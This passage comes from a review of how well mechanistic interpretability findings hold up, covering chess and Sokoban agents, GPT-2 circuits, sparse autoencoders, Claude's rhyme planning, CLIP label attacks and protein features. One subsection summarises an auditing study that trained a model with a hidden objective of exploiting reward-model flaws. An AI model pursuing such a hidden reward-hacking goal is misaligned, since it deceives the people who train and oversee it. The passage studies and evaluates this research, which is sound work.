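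Next, they calculated a direction in Leela's activations that would make it focus less on reducing the opponent's threats. They used positions from ordinary computer chess games to find the direction and a general set of 10,000 puzzles to choose where and how strongly to apply it. The best setting added the same change to all 64 squares at the second-to-last layer. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that hadn't influenced the choice of setting.

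The same change raised the solve rate on the general set from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Steering with safety-related directions improved the results much more than steering with random ones, which supports the claim that a preference for caution contributes to the failures.

On the general set, steering led Leela to solve 62.4% of forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had ever solved. Nearly half of the 519 gains therefore came from puzzles with no earlier answer to restore, so the result doesn't show that steering works only by restoring answers the network had already found. Making Leela more aggressive helps partly because aggressive moves are so often correct in puzzles. The steering result also doesn't identify which components produce the caution, and Stockfish's formulas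 are only a stand-in for whatever Leela represents. The researchers found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but ran their causal tests on only one.

Sandmann and colleagues tested Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, and it chose the right move in 99.4% of them. If these positions had appeared in training, the policy network would have learned to prefer the winning move, so the training objective doesn't explain the failures. The researchers suspect that the network applied a heuristic suited to ordinary positions.

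### Why a working algorithm can lose

A network's output combines many computations, so one algorithm can run correctly and still be outweighed by others. Suppose a chess network is choosing between a winning sacrifice and a quiet move that start with equal scores. Look-ahead adds 3 to the sacrifice's score, and a general preference for safety adds 4 to the quiet move's. Softmax then gives the sacrifice a probability of 27%, so the network plays the quiet move. Removing look-ahead lowers that probability to 2% but doesn't change the move.

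A researcher who measures move probabilities would correctly conclude that the output depends on look-ahead, but one who checks only the chosen move would see no effect. Similarly, in one of the forgotten puzzles, a checkmate in two, cutting the connection in L12H12 reduced the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. This is a large drop in log odds, but Leela wouldn't have played the move even with the connection intact.

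A claim that a network uses some information therefore needs to specify which output depends on that information and in which positions. To predict the move, a researcher also has to know what else contributes to each score, how strongly, and when. Circuit studies that examine only a network's successes will tend to miss these other contributions, because in those cases the network's behaviour matches the algorithm. The researchers needed to know the right move to tell whether the change in Leela's preference between layers made its choice better or worse.

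### Human concepts in AlphaZero

The idea of using Stockfish's formulas as a list of chess concepts came from an earlier study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021). AlphaZero, whose training method Leela follows, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes to reconstruct human concepts from AlphaZero's activations, layer by layer and at successive stages of training.

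The probes reliably reconstructed many of the concepts, though usually incompletely. As with the random copy of BERT, a probe can partly succeed on a network that has learned nothing, so changes over training are more informative than a single good score. The study also tracked how strongly different concepts were related to AlphaZero's evaluation of positions as it learned. These relationships describe its style of play, but they don't show that the network uses the concepts.

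*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) combined probes with behavioural tests to study a version of AlphaZero that plays Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite sides. The probes tested whether its activations encoded a concept, and the behavioural tests used specially chosen positions to check whether it could use that concept to win. By the end of training, it could use all the helpful concepts tested, but in 25% of the tests for concepts describing moves to avoid, it still played moves that couldn't affect the result. The behavioural tests are a useful check, but passing both kinds of test doesn't prove that the information the probe found produced the winning move.

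Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that people don't already have. They used its training history to select complex positions, then searched its activations for sparse directions that might represent new ideas. A candidate had to be teachable to another AI agent, to show that it carried useful information, and novel according to a mathematical comparison of AlphaZero's games with human ones. That comparison had shown that AlphaZero's games contain features missing from human play.

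Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied example positions for the concepts, to test whether people could understand and apply them. The researchers treat this as validation that humans can learn from AlphaZero. There is a similar hope that biologists will learn from protein models, but learning is easier to test in chess because a strong engine can score a student's moves immediately. Four players are too few to estimate how well such teaching works in general, and experts may find good moves in the examples without using the intended concept. Even a concept that every student learns might usefully describe AlphaZero's play without being a step in how it chooses a move. Testing whether it is such a step would require changing the corresponding activity inside AlphaZero and predicting which moves it would then play.

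## How well tested are the best-known findings in language models?

Two of the best-known findings about language models, induction heads and the indirect-object circuit, rest largely on artificial tasks with a single right answer, such as repeating a random sequence or completing a sentence from a template. Researchers have often used such tasks because most sentences, unlike a chess puzzle with one winning move, have many acceptable continuations. The strongest evidence for both findings comes from models far smaller than today's chatbots.

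### Induction heads

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later says "Mrs" again. An induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Mrs" and makes "Dursley" more likely. It can find that token because another attention head, in an earlier layer, copies information about each token into the token after it, including information about "Mrs" into "Dursley".

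Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identify induction heads by showing a model the same random sequence twice. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's probability. A random sequence leaves little else for the head to respond to, as does a drawn curve used to test a vision model.

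Olsson and colleagues' main hypothesis is much broader. They propose that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, which is language models' ability to predict later tokens better than early ones because they have more text to go on. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's prediction error is at the 500th token than at the 50th. Early in training, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, the right token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads appeared in the same short period. Models with only one layer, which can't form the necessary pair of heads, showed neither change.

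Two changes that happen together may have a common cause. For instance, the models might have learned to combine the work of different layers, which would help many mechanisms at once. Olsson and colleagues raise this objection, and two of their interventions partly address it. When they altered the design so that a single layer could form an induction head, one-layer models acquired in-context learning too, and larger models acquired it earlier. When they removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared.

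"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no experiments that remove heads from its largest models. For those models, it rates the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as correlational.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) fills part of the gap. Removing the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights reduced their performance on synthetic sequences to chance. A model with 3 billion weights also did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads did little harm. This is good evidence that the models use induction heads, but only on sequences designed to require in-context learning.

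Other researchers have studied how induction heads form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that they form later when contexts are longer. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe a method called clamping, in which experimenters hold chosen activations fixed during training. This should distinguish causes from coincidences better than observing that two curves rise together.

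### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two named people gives the other something. If Mary and John are out shopping and the text continues "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences built from templates. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) points out that the task suits interpretability research because the answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score.

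In the proposed circuit, one group of attention heads detects at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. Another group moves this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the "name mover" heads attend less to "John". The name movers then attend to the other name and copy it to the output. Including supporting heads, the circuit contains 26 of GPT-2's 144 heads.

To trace the connections, the team replaced the signal from one head to another with the signal it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names, then measured how far the preference for "Mary" fell. They also used the name movers' weights to calculate what each head would do if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The weights therefore support the claim that these heads copy names,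 just as weights support the account of the curve detectors.

Wang and colleagues understood other steps less well. The circuit's induction heads seem to pass on the position of the first "John" instead of copying what came after it. Heads get the name "induction head" from what they do in one test, and they can do something else in other contexts. The team couldn't explain why the middle group attends to the second "John". They left the MLP blocks out of their analysis, even though GPT-2 can't do the task without those after the first layer.

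Removing all the name movers reduced performance by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. These backup heads are a real example of the problem in the two-pixel network, where deleting one part reveals nothing because there is a spare copy of Q.

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit by its logit difference, the logarithm of the right name's probability divided by the wrong name's. GPT-2 averages 3.56, and the circuit reached 87% of that when everything outside it was set to its average activity. In a stricter test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to see whether performance dropped equally in both. It did for random sets of heads, but a deliberate search found sets for which the two scores differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as GPT-2's original score. The circuit therefore leaves out parts that GPT-2 can use for the task, as the team acknowledges.

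### What the 87% depends on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with small changes in method. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads. Ablating individual connections instead raised the median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit scored the right name above the wrong one by a wider margin than GPT-2 does. Replacing the ablated activity with activity from one other sentence, instead of an average, lowered the score. Some combinations of choices pushed it below zero, meaning that the circuit scored the wrong name higher.

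The result also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. The percentages for real sentences also varied widely, so the circuit matches GPT-2 on average partly because it exceeds GPT-2's logit difference on some sentences and falls short on others.

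There is a good reason to replace heads' outputs with averages, as Wang and colleagues did, rather than with zeros. In every sentence of the task, the next word should be a name. Zeros delete that information, while averages keep it and remove only what differs between sentences. Miller and colleagues accept both methods but say they define different tasks. The circuit has to choose between names in both, but with zeros it also has to work out that a name comes next.

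Researchers found the same ambiguity in networks whose algorithm they knew. Tracr is a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. In one such network, one connection carries only information about positions, which is the same for every input. This connection belongs to the correct circuit if researchers ablate it by setting its activity to zero, but not if they replace its activity with that from another input. So even knowing the whole algorithm doesn't settle which parts count as "the circuit". The 85% threshold for the protein models' repeat circuits is also hard to interpret without knowing how the team ablated the rest of the model.

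### GPT-2's mistakes

A circuit that explains GPT-2's behaviour should also reproduce its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) collected 884 sentences on which GPT-2 preferred the wrong name. In their version of the test that uses averages, the published circuit had a faithfulness of 96% and agreed with GPT-2 on 99.5% of the sentences GPT-2 got right, but it reproduced only 15% of the mistakes and chose the right name in the rest.

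Mistakes are often close calls that any small disturbance could reverse, so the team compared them with equally close right answers, and the gap remained.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for omitted heads that would restore the mistakes, and added 63 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence to the circuit. On new sentences, this raised the share of mistakes reproduced from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41% of the mistakes, and biasing the original circuit towards the wrong name reproduced 20%.

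Some of the restored heads carry information about the object in the sentence. Of the 137 mistakes that the larger circuit newly reproduced, 107 disappeared when the team replaced this information with what the heads would carry if the object were a snack. GPT-2's choice of recipient therefore depends partly on what John is giving, which the proposed algorithm leaves out. As with Leela's forgotten puzzles, researchers who looked only at overall success missed influences that decide the difficult cases.

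### Two circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, question whether GPT-2 has a single circuit for this task. They used an automatic search to find a small set of connections that can do the task when everything else is set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing those connections. The two sets have 1,158 and 1,289 connections but share only 96, about as many as chance would produce. Each set chose the right name every time. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit found this way is one valid mechanism among many.

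The experiment shows that each set is sufficient, but not that GPT-2 normally relies on both. When the researchers removed the first set from the full network, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second set's connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the second set works only when the rest of the network is inactive. In the second case, the search may have produced a circuit that GPT-2 never uses in normal operation.

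This is a serious problem for any circuit supported mainly by a high faithfulness score. It is less serious for the claim that the name movers copy names, because evidence from their weights also supports that claim.

The published circuit is now too well known to be a fair test for automated interpreters. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 lists the circuit's main groups of attention heads from memory, although it credits the work to the wrong organisation.

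### Features that another model labels

Researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders to study what language models represent outside such narrow tasks. Text has no equivalent of Swiss-Prot, so researchers usually have another language model label the features, then score each label by how well it predicts the feature's activity on new passages.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores fail to separate trained models from random ones. Simon and Zou's database test, by contrast, distinguished a trained protein model from a shuffled one.

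Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the autoencoder partly random instead of the language model. In some versions they fixed each feature's direction at random, or let it move only a limited distance from a random start. In others they fixed what activates each feature. These baselines did almost as well as fully trained autoencoders:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
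|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting activity from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A defender of autoencoders can reply that the baselines are only partly random. Korznikov and colleagues froze or restricted one half of each autoencoder and trained the other half normally. The most lenient baseline also let each direction move until its cosine similarity to its starting point fell to 0.8, where 1 means identical. A direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a target unrelated to its starting point. Two random directions in a model of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could align the features with new targets far better than chance.

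This reply successfully defends some of the features, but not the tests. If an autoencoder scores almost as well when its directions must stay close to random ones, a high score isn't enough to show that it has found the directions the language model uses.

The same team also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, so they could check how many the autoencoders recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four still captured 71% of the variation in the data. When every feature was equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9%, while the others found almost none.

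The artificial data may be unusually difficult. About 20 features were active at once in 100 dimensions, a ratio of 20%, compared with 3% to 14% in the team's experiments on a real model. But that can't explain why one design succeeded on the same data where the other three failed. A user who saw only the reconstruction scores wouldn't have known which design to trust.

Korznikov and colleagues cite other work showing that features depend on how training starts and that autoencoders do poorly on practical tasks. The papers they cite include Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. A simpler method may also do nearly as well, judging by the title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

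Different runs could find different selections of real features, or divide the same information more or less finely, as protein autoencoders do with metal-binding sites. This is a reasonable argument that the features describe what a model represents, but it gives no reason to think that any one feature is a separate part of the computation.

### Planning a rhyme

Researchers learn more from features when they trace how the features work together in a computation and then intervene on it. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to a sparse autoencoder and uses sparse features to approximate the outputs of the model's MLP blocks. They then used it to build attribution graphs, which show how strongly features influenced one another and the output on a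 single prompt.

In one well-known example, Claude was given the first line of a poem, ending in "grab it", and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. This suggests that Claude was considering possible rhymes before it began the second line, rather than looking for one only when it reached the last word.

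If these features hold a plan, changing them at that point should change how the line ends. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they also added "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They tried this kind of substitution on 25 poems, and it worked about 70% of the time.

This is good evidence for a use claim, because suppressing a random feature might have spoiled the poem but would have been very unlikely to produce a well-formed line leading up to a particular new word. The mechanism is less clear than in the Sokoban agent, where kernels show how a route grows from square to square. No comparable account explains how "rabbit" shapes each word before the end of the line.

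Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs describe an imitation of the model that leaves some of the model's activity unexplained. The graphs also don't show why attention heads attend where they do. They say the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among the successes.

### The same steps in single neurons

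Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that it goes through an intermediate step, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the same steps in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, using its own neurons instead of a transcoder's features.

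Arora and colleagues found small circuits made of individual neurons, which many researchers had assumed were too polysemantic for this. They argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring an MLP block's output, where the neurons' activity is already mixed. Measuring the neurons before the mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better estimate of each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on a task of matching verbs to singular or plural subjects.

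For the Dallas question, the method picked out 257 neurons. The team selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the categories that Lindsey and colleagues had found. The interventions are better evidence than this match, because the team knew the categories and chose the neurons by hand. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, and changing the activity of any of the other five groups except "state" also changed its top answer.

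The team then tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 similar questions. In most cases, changing the neuron's activity switched the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

These results make the intermediate step more believable, since it appears in another model and with another method. They also weaken the case for treating the transcoder's features as the natural units of the computation, because researchers can give much the same account using ordinary neurons. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

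### Planting an objective

Anyone can check that Austin is the capital of Texas or that "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it", but researchers have no comparable way to check whether a feature represents sarcasm or whether a model intends to mislead. They use substitutes such as labels from people, the judgement of another language model, or the text a model writes after steering. Amplifying a feature labelled "deception" may produce deceptive text, but a person or a model still has to judge that text, and the feature may also represent fiction or role-play.

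Researchers can create part of the missing ground truth about a model's intent by training a model to have a hidden objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three identified it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

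The test can show that an answer is wrong, which a label written by another model usually can't. However, an investigator can also discover a planted objective by reading the training data or questioning the model, so a correct answer doesn't by itself validate any feature. The researchers also know only what they trained the model to do, not which of its activations represent the objective or how those activations lead to its answers. They would know this for a network compiled with Tracr, but such networks are far too small to have anything like an intention.

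## Which interpretations predicted something before it was tested?

Researchers usually name a feature or trace a circuit after watching what the network does, so it is unsurprising when their interpretation fits what they saw. A few have also used their interpretation to predict the effect of an input or intervention that nobody had tried, and then tested the prediction. A successful prediction of this kind seems to be better evidence than another good fit, though how much better depends on the prediction.

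### Why a prediction can count for more than a fit

In 1818, Augustin Fresnel entered a competition at the French Academy of Sciences with a theory of light as a wave. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, worked out that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot in the middle. Poisson thought this was absurd. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and found the spot.

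Fresnel hadn't adjusted his theory to fit the spot, and the rival theory, that light consists of particles, gave no reason to expect one. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that if successful scientific theories were not at least roughly true, their success would be a miracle. This is the no-miracles argument, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi use to defend realism about interpretability findings. Probability theory makes the reasoning more precise. If E is the predicted result, then

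odds after seeing E = odds before × P(E if the interpretation is true) / P(E if it is false)

Suppose someone gives an interpretation even odds of being right, and a result is 90% likely if it is. If the result would have a 10% chance of occurring if the interpretation were wrong, observing it raises the odds to nine to one. If that chance were 80%, the odds would rise only to nine to eight.

Ian Hacking based his realism on intervention. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he argued that people who can use electrons as a tool have good reason to believe in them, even if their theories about electrons turn out to be wrong. His example was physicists who sprayed electrons onto a metal ball to change its charge, as one step in a search for something else. Steering a network provides similar evidence, although a steering direction can work even if its label is wrong.

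The standard objection, which Larry Laudan made in 1981, is that false theories have often predicted well. Fresnel's theory of light is a favourite example, because its waves travelled through an ether that doesn't exist. Realists reply that Poisson derived the bright spot from the mathematics of waves, which physicists kept, and didn't need the ether. On this view, a successful prediction supports only the parts of a theory used to derive it. This matters for interpretability because many predictions depend on only a small part of the interpretation they are supposed to confirm.

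So there are three things to ask about each case:

- Did the researchers fix the prediction in advance, including details such as how strongly to steer? An older fact can also serve, provided nobody used it to build the interpretation.
- Would the result have been unlikely otherwise?
- Would a rival interpretation of the same network have led to the same prediction?

The first question is the hardest to answer from published work, because when a paper presents an interpretation and its consequence together, readers have to take the researchers' word for which came first. This applies to all the attacks and steering experiments described here.

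### Attacks that a simpler account also predicts

The best-known case comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images to captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) reports neurons in CLIP that respond to a photograph of something, a drawing of it and its written name. If CLIP recognises objects partly through such neurons, writing the name of one object on another should mislead it. The team stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with more than 99% confidence.

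The researchers then automatically added text to many ImageNet photographs, covering no more than about a tenth of each picture. The success rate was about 95% when the target was "iPod" but only about 36% when they used dollar signs to make CLIP classify the picture as a piggy bank.

The prediction that a written label would make CLIP misclassify an apple wasn't very risky. CLIP's developers had already reported that it could read words in images, and its training rewarded it for matching pictures to text. Anyone who knew this might have tried the label without examining any neurons. The attack supports the claim that CLIP mixes up written and pictured objects, but it provides little evidence about whether particular neurons are responsible.

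The piggy bank attack is the better test, despite its lower success rate. Goh and colleagues had already found a neuron that responds both to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs. Matching written words to category names would not explain that link. The attack could still work for another reason, since dollar signs and piggy banks both have to do with money and CLIP learned from captions. To rule this out, researchers would have to silence the neuron and see whether the attack stops working.

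In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) used neuron labels to design attacks on an image classifier. They extended Network Dissection, which matches units to labelled pixels, so that a label could combine several concepts, as in "water or river, and not blue". For a given type of scene, they read the labels of the units with the largest weights and crudely edited a photograph to match or violate them. The classifier's answer changed as the labels implied.

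They illustrated this with a handful of examples, which can't give a success rate. Some of the edits also fooled other classifiers, whose units they hadn't labelled. That makes the attack more useful but weaker as evidence about any one unit, because different networks trained on the same photographs could all have learned that a certain colour or object goes with a certain scene. Someone could guess that from the photographs alone.

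SNAFUE, a program released in 2022, automates the search for such images. It generates synthetic patches that make a classifier err, finds ordinary photographs that produce similar activity inside the network, and pastes those into other pictures. It finds far more weaknesses than people do by hand. But it tries many candidates and keeps the successful ones, and people describe the weaknesses afterwards, so the attacks succeed without anyone first using an interpretation to predict them.

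Wang and colleagues designed a similar attack from the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. The circuit selects "Mary" by suppressing the name that has appeared twice, "John", so a second mention of Mary should cause errors. With a sentence added that mentioned Mary again, GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in about 23% of cases, compared with 0.7% normally. Mentioning John again instead left the error rate at about 0.4%, which shows that the added sentence alone doesn't cause the errors.

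However, this prediction follows from the rule "choose the name that has appeared once" alone. Someone who had never examined GPT-2's internals could have proposed that rule and designed the same sentences. The attack is therefore good evidence for the rule but provides almost no evidence about the 26 attention heads.

The attack also worked less well than the rule alone would suggest. If GPT-2 only avoided repeated names, it would have had to guess when both names were repeated, and been wrong about half the time. It was still right in more than three-quarters of cases, so it must use something else too. One candidate is the circuit's tendency to attend to the second "John".

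### Frequency detectors in networks and mice

In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) describe fifteen neurons in InceptionV1 that they hadn't expected to find. Each responds when one side of its image patch contains fine detail (high frequency) and the other side is smooth or blurred (low frequency). A typical example is a hummingbird's head feathers against an out-of-focus background. The neurons are in layer 3a, alongside the early curve detectors, which are the kind of feature people expected to find in an image classifier.

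A network could build such a neuron in at least two ways. It could combine earlier neurons that already have a direction, or it could combine neurons that respond to fine or coarse texture anywhere, placing the fine ones on one side and the coarse ones on the other. The weights suggest the second design, because all fifteen detectors get their input mainly from the same two groups of neurons, one for fine textures and one for coarse.

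The team tested this reading of the weights. They used the weights to calculate a combination of neurons for each group, then drew textures at different frequencies and angles. If the reading was correct, both combinations should respond to frequency and mostly ignore angle, and they did. The test was modest because pictures generated for the two combinations had already suggested the answer, but a combination that tracked one particular pattern would have failed it.

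Schubert and colleagues also found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always 29% to 33% of the way through the network. They suggested that frequency detection might be common in natural vision too. Unlike the attacks, this suggestion has a public date, January 2021, but it was too tentative for any experiment to refute.

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, February 2026) appears to confirm a network's predictions about neurons in mice. The team recorded neurons in the first visual area of the cortex while mice looked at 5,100 photographs, and trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response. They then used the network to design 20 images per neuron that differed as much as possible but should all excite that neuron. When they showed these images to the same mice, the neurons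 responded at 75% of the level that their single best image produced, compared with the 85% the network had predicted.

The images showed that many neurons divide their patch of the visual field into two parts. One part responds best to a fixed pattern, and the other responds to almost any piece of a certain texture. In about 77% of the neurons analysed, the texture part preferred finer detail. Ding and colleagues note that this closely parallels high-low frequency detectors.

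The report that mice have similar cells is broadly right, but the mouse neurons seem more selective than the artificial ones. Replacing the fixed pattern with random pieces of photographs reduced responses to 55%, though some of those pieces would have had the wrong frequency as well as the wrong pattern. Orientation is also a cue, along with frequency. In tests with artificial boundaries, 39% of neurons preferred a boundary defined by frequency alone, 22% one defined by orientation alone, and 38% one defined by both.

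Ding and colleagues ran those boundary tests on their model of the neurons, not on live mice. The model is a convolutional network, and such networks evidently learn frequency boundaries easily. The experiments on live mice do support the division into two parts. Images with one fixed part and one textured part worked nearly as well as the original designs (86%), while images made entirely of texture reached only 31%.

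The mouse study wasn't a test of the earlier suggestion. It used the recordings to determine what the neurons preferred, and the comparison with InceptionV1 comes in the discussion. The agreement still makes it less likely that the artificial detectors are a quirk of one network or of how people studied it, because nobody used mouse neurons to find them. But the mouse results can't confirm how InceptionV1 builds its detectors, since the evidence for that is in the network's weights.

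### A bigger Sokoban board

Taufeeque and colleagues used their account of the Sokoban agent to repair one of its failures. The agent, trained only on 10 × 10 boards, could solve one 20 × 20 level but failed when the team enlarged the same design to 30 × 30 or 40 × 40. On the 40 × 40 version, the activity marking the planned route faded after 10 to 15 squares.

The kernels that extend a route could explain this. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each new square on the route gets 80% of the activity of the one before it. After 10 squares, 11% of the original activity remains, and after 40 squares only about 0.01%. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the 80% to 96%, which leaves 20% of the activity after 40 squares. The real network is more complicated, but this is the reasoning behind the repair.

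With the weights scaled up by 1.2, the agent solved the 40 × 40 level. It also solved a zigzag level at sizes up to 25 × 25, where it had previously failed above 15 × 15. The main text of the paper gives the factor as 1.4, but in the appendix the factor that worked is 1.2, and with 1.4 the network gets stuck in a loop on a 40 × 40 level, with chaotic activity elsewhere on the board. In the invented example, a factor of 1.4 would make the activity grow by 12% at every square instead of fading, which could stop the network from abandoning a bad route.

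A small change to the weights let the agent plan over distances it had never met in training. This is impressive as engineering but less so as a prediction, because the team tried several ways of scaling the weights and reported the one that worked best, so the details didn't follow from the interpretation alone. They tested two level designs, both their own, and didn't give a success rate over a wider set.

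The choice of weights is a bigger problem. The team scaled up all the kernels that update the network's hidden state, including those of channels that don't store routes. If the path channels hold the plan and their kernels extend it, scaling up those kernels alone should have been enough, but the team found that this worked less well. This may be because the signals that stop a route at a wall have to grow in step with those that extend it. Still, the more specific prediction did worse, and someone who had only seen the activity fade, and knew nothing about path channels, might well have thought of scaling up all the kernels.

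### Missing entries in protein databases

A protein feature's apparent false alarms can also serve as predictions, because each may point to an entry missing from the database. Simon and Zou published three such cases.

In the first case, all but one of the proteins that strongly activated a certain feature had an entry for a Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. InterPro, the second database, lists a Nudix motif for the remaining protein. In the second case, a feature pointed to an unlisted domain from a family of protein-cutting enzymes, and entries in other databases again supported this. In the third, a feature suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, but Simon and Zou say this needs further validation.

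Two of the three predictions were confirmed, but the cases were chosen as illustrations, so this isn't a confirmation rate. The confirmation from InterPro is also less specific than the prediction, because it shows that the Nudix motif is somewhere in the protein, while the feature picks out a single amino acid. InterPro's entries are older than the feature, but they can still test the prediction because nobody used them to train the autoencoder or to match its features with Swiss-Prot.

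Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) did the same thing on a larger scale in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*. Their program compares the three-dimensional shapes of the regions where a feature is active and flags proteins that have the right shape but no label. It found at least 491 missing entries in CATH, a database that classifies proteins by structure. It also matched 8,077 little-known proteins from environmental DNA to proteins that biologists have already characterised. Only 615 of the 10,240 features were consistent enough for this second task.

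These figures count the program's proposals. A matching shape is a check on the feature, since the protein model received only sequences. But the people who maintain the database must judge whether an entry is missing, and laboratory tests are needed to show whether the protein does what the entry implies.

LeAnn Lindsey's *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself* describes a search for new proteins in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. About half of phage genes have no known function. Lindsey's team used a protein language model to look for proteins that were new to science, and found that most of the candidates were not new but had been missed by the usual annotation methods. If missing entries are this common, it is not very surprising that a feature finds some of them.

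Shared ancestry is a problem here too, because a feature that responds to the general similarity among Nudix proteins would identify the unlabelled member just as well as one that responds to the motif.

The experiments on mutated proteins partly address this question. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* used no laboratory measurements to find or label the features, so the link between silenced features and lost function is a prediction.

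Some predictions have not yet been tested. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examines which amino acids help nanobodies (small antibody fragments) withstand heat. Some of the features it describes pick out amino acids already known to do this, and others pick out candidates that nobody has characterised. A laboratory could replace these candidates and measure whether the nanobody unfolds at a lower temperature. Because the candidates are already published, the prediction would clearly predate the test.

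### Predictions that a rival would have got wrong

The second Sokoban experiment was much smaller than the one on the 40 × 40 level but was a stricter test of the interpretation. It tested the claim by Taufeeque and colleagues that the agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route connects first, not because the agent compares their lengths.

To distinguish between these explanations, they built a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route. They set the network's starting activity by hand so that it already represented all but the last two squares of each route. An agent that compared lengths should still have chosen the 7-square route, but the network chose the 13-square one. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter.

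The first result is useful because it counts against the idea that the agent compares lengths. But if the first route to connect always wins, two routes with the same number of missing squares should have tied. The researchers explain that the longer route arrived with stronger activity because it finished in a straight line, and straight kernels have larger weights than turning ones. This follows from their account, but it isn't clear that they expected it beforehand. The second result fits both explanations because the shorter route was also closer to completion. A clearer test would leave two squares missing from the longer route and three from the shorter. The researchers also tested only one level, with a starting state that the network might never produce on its own.

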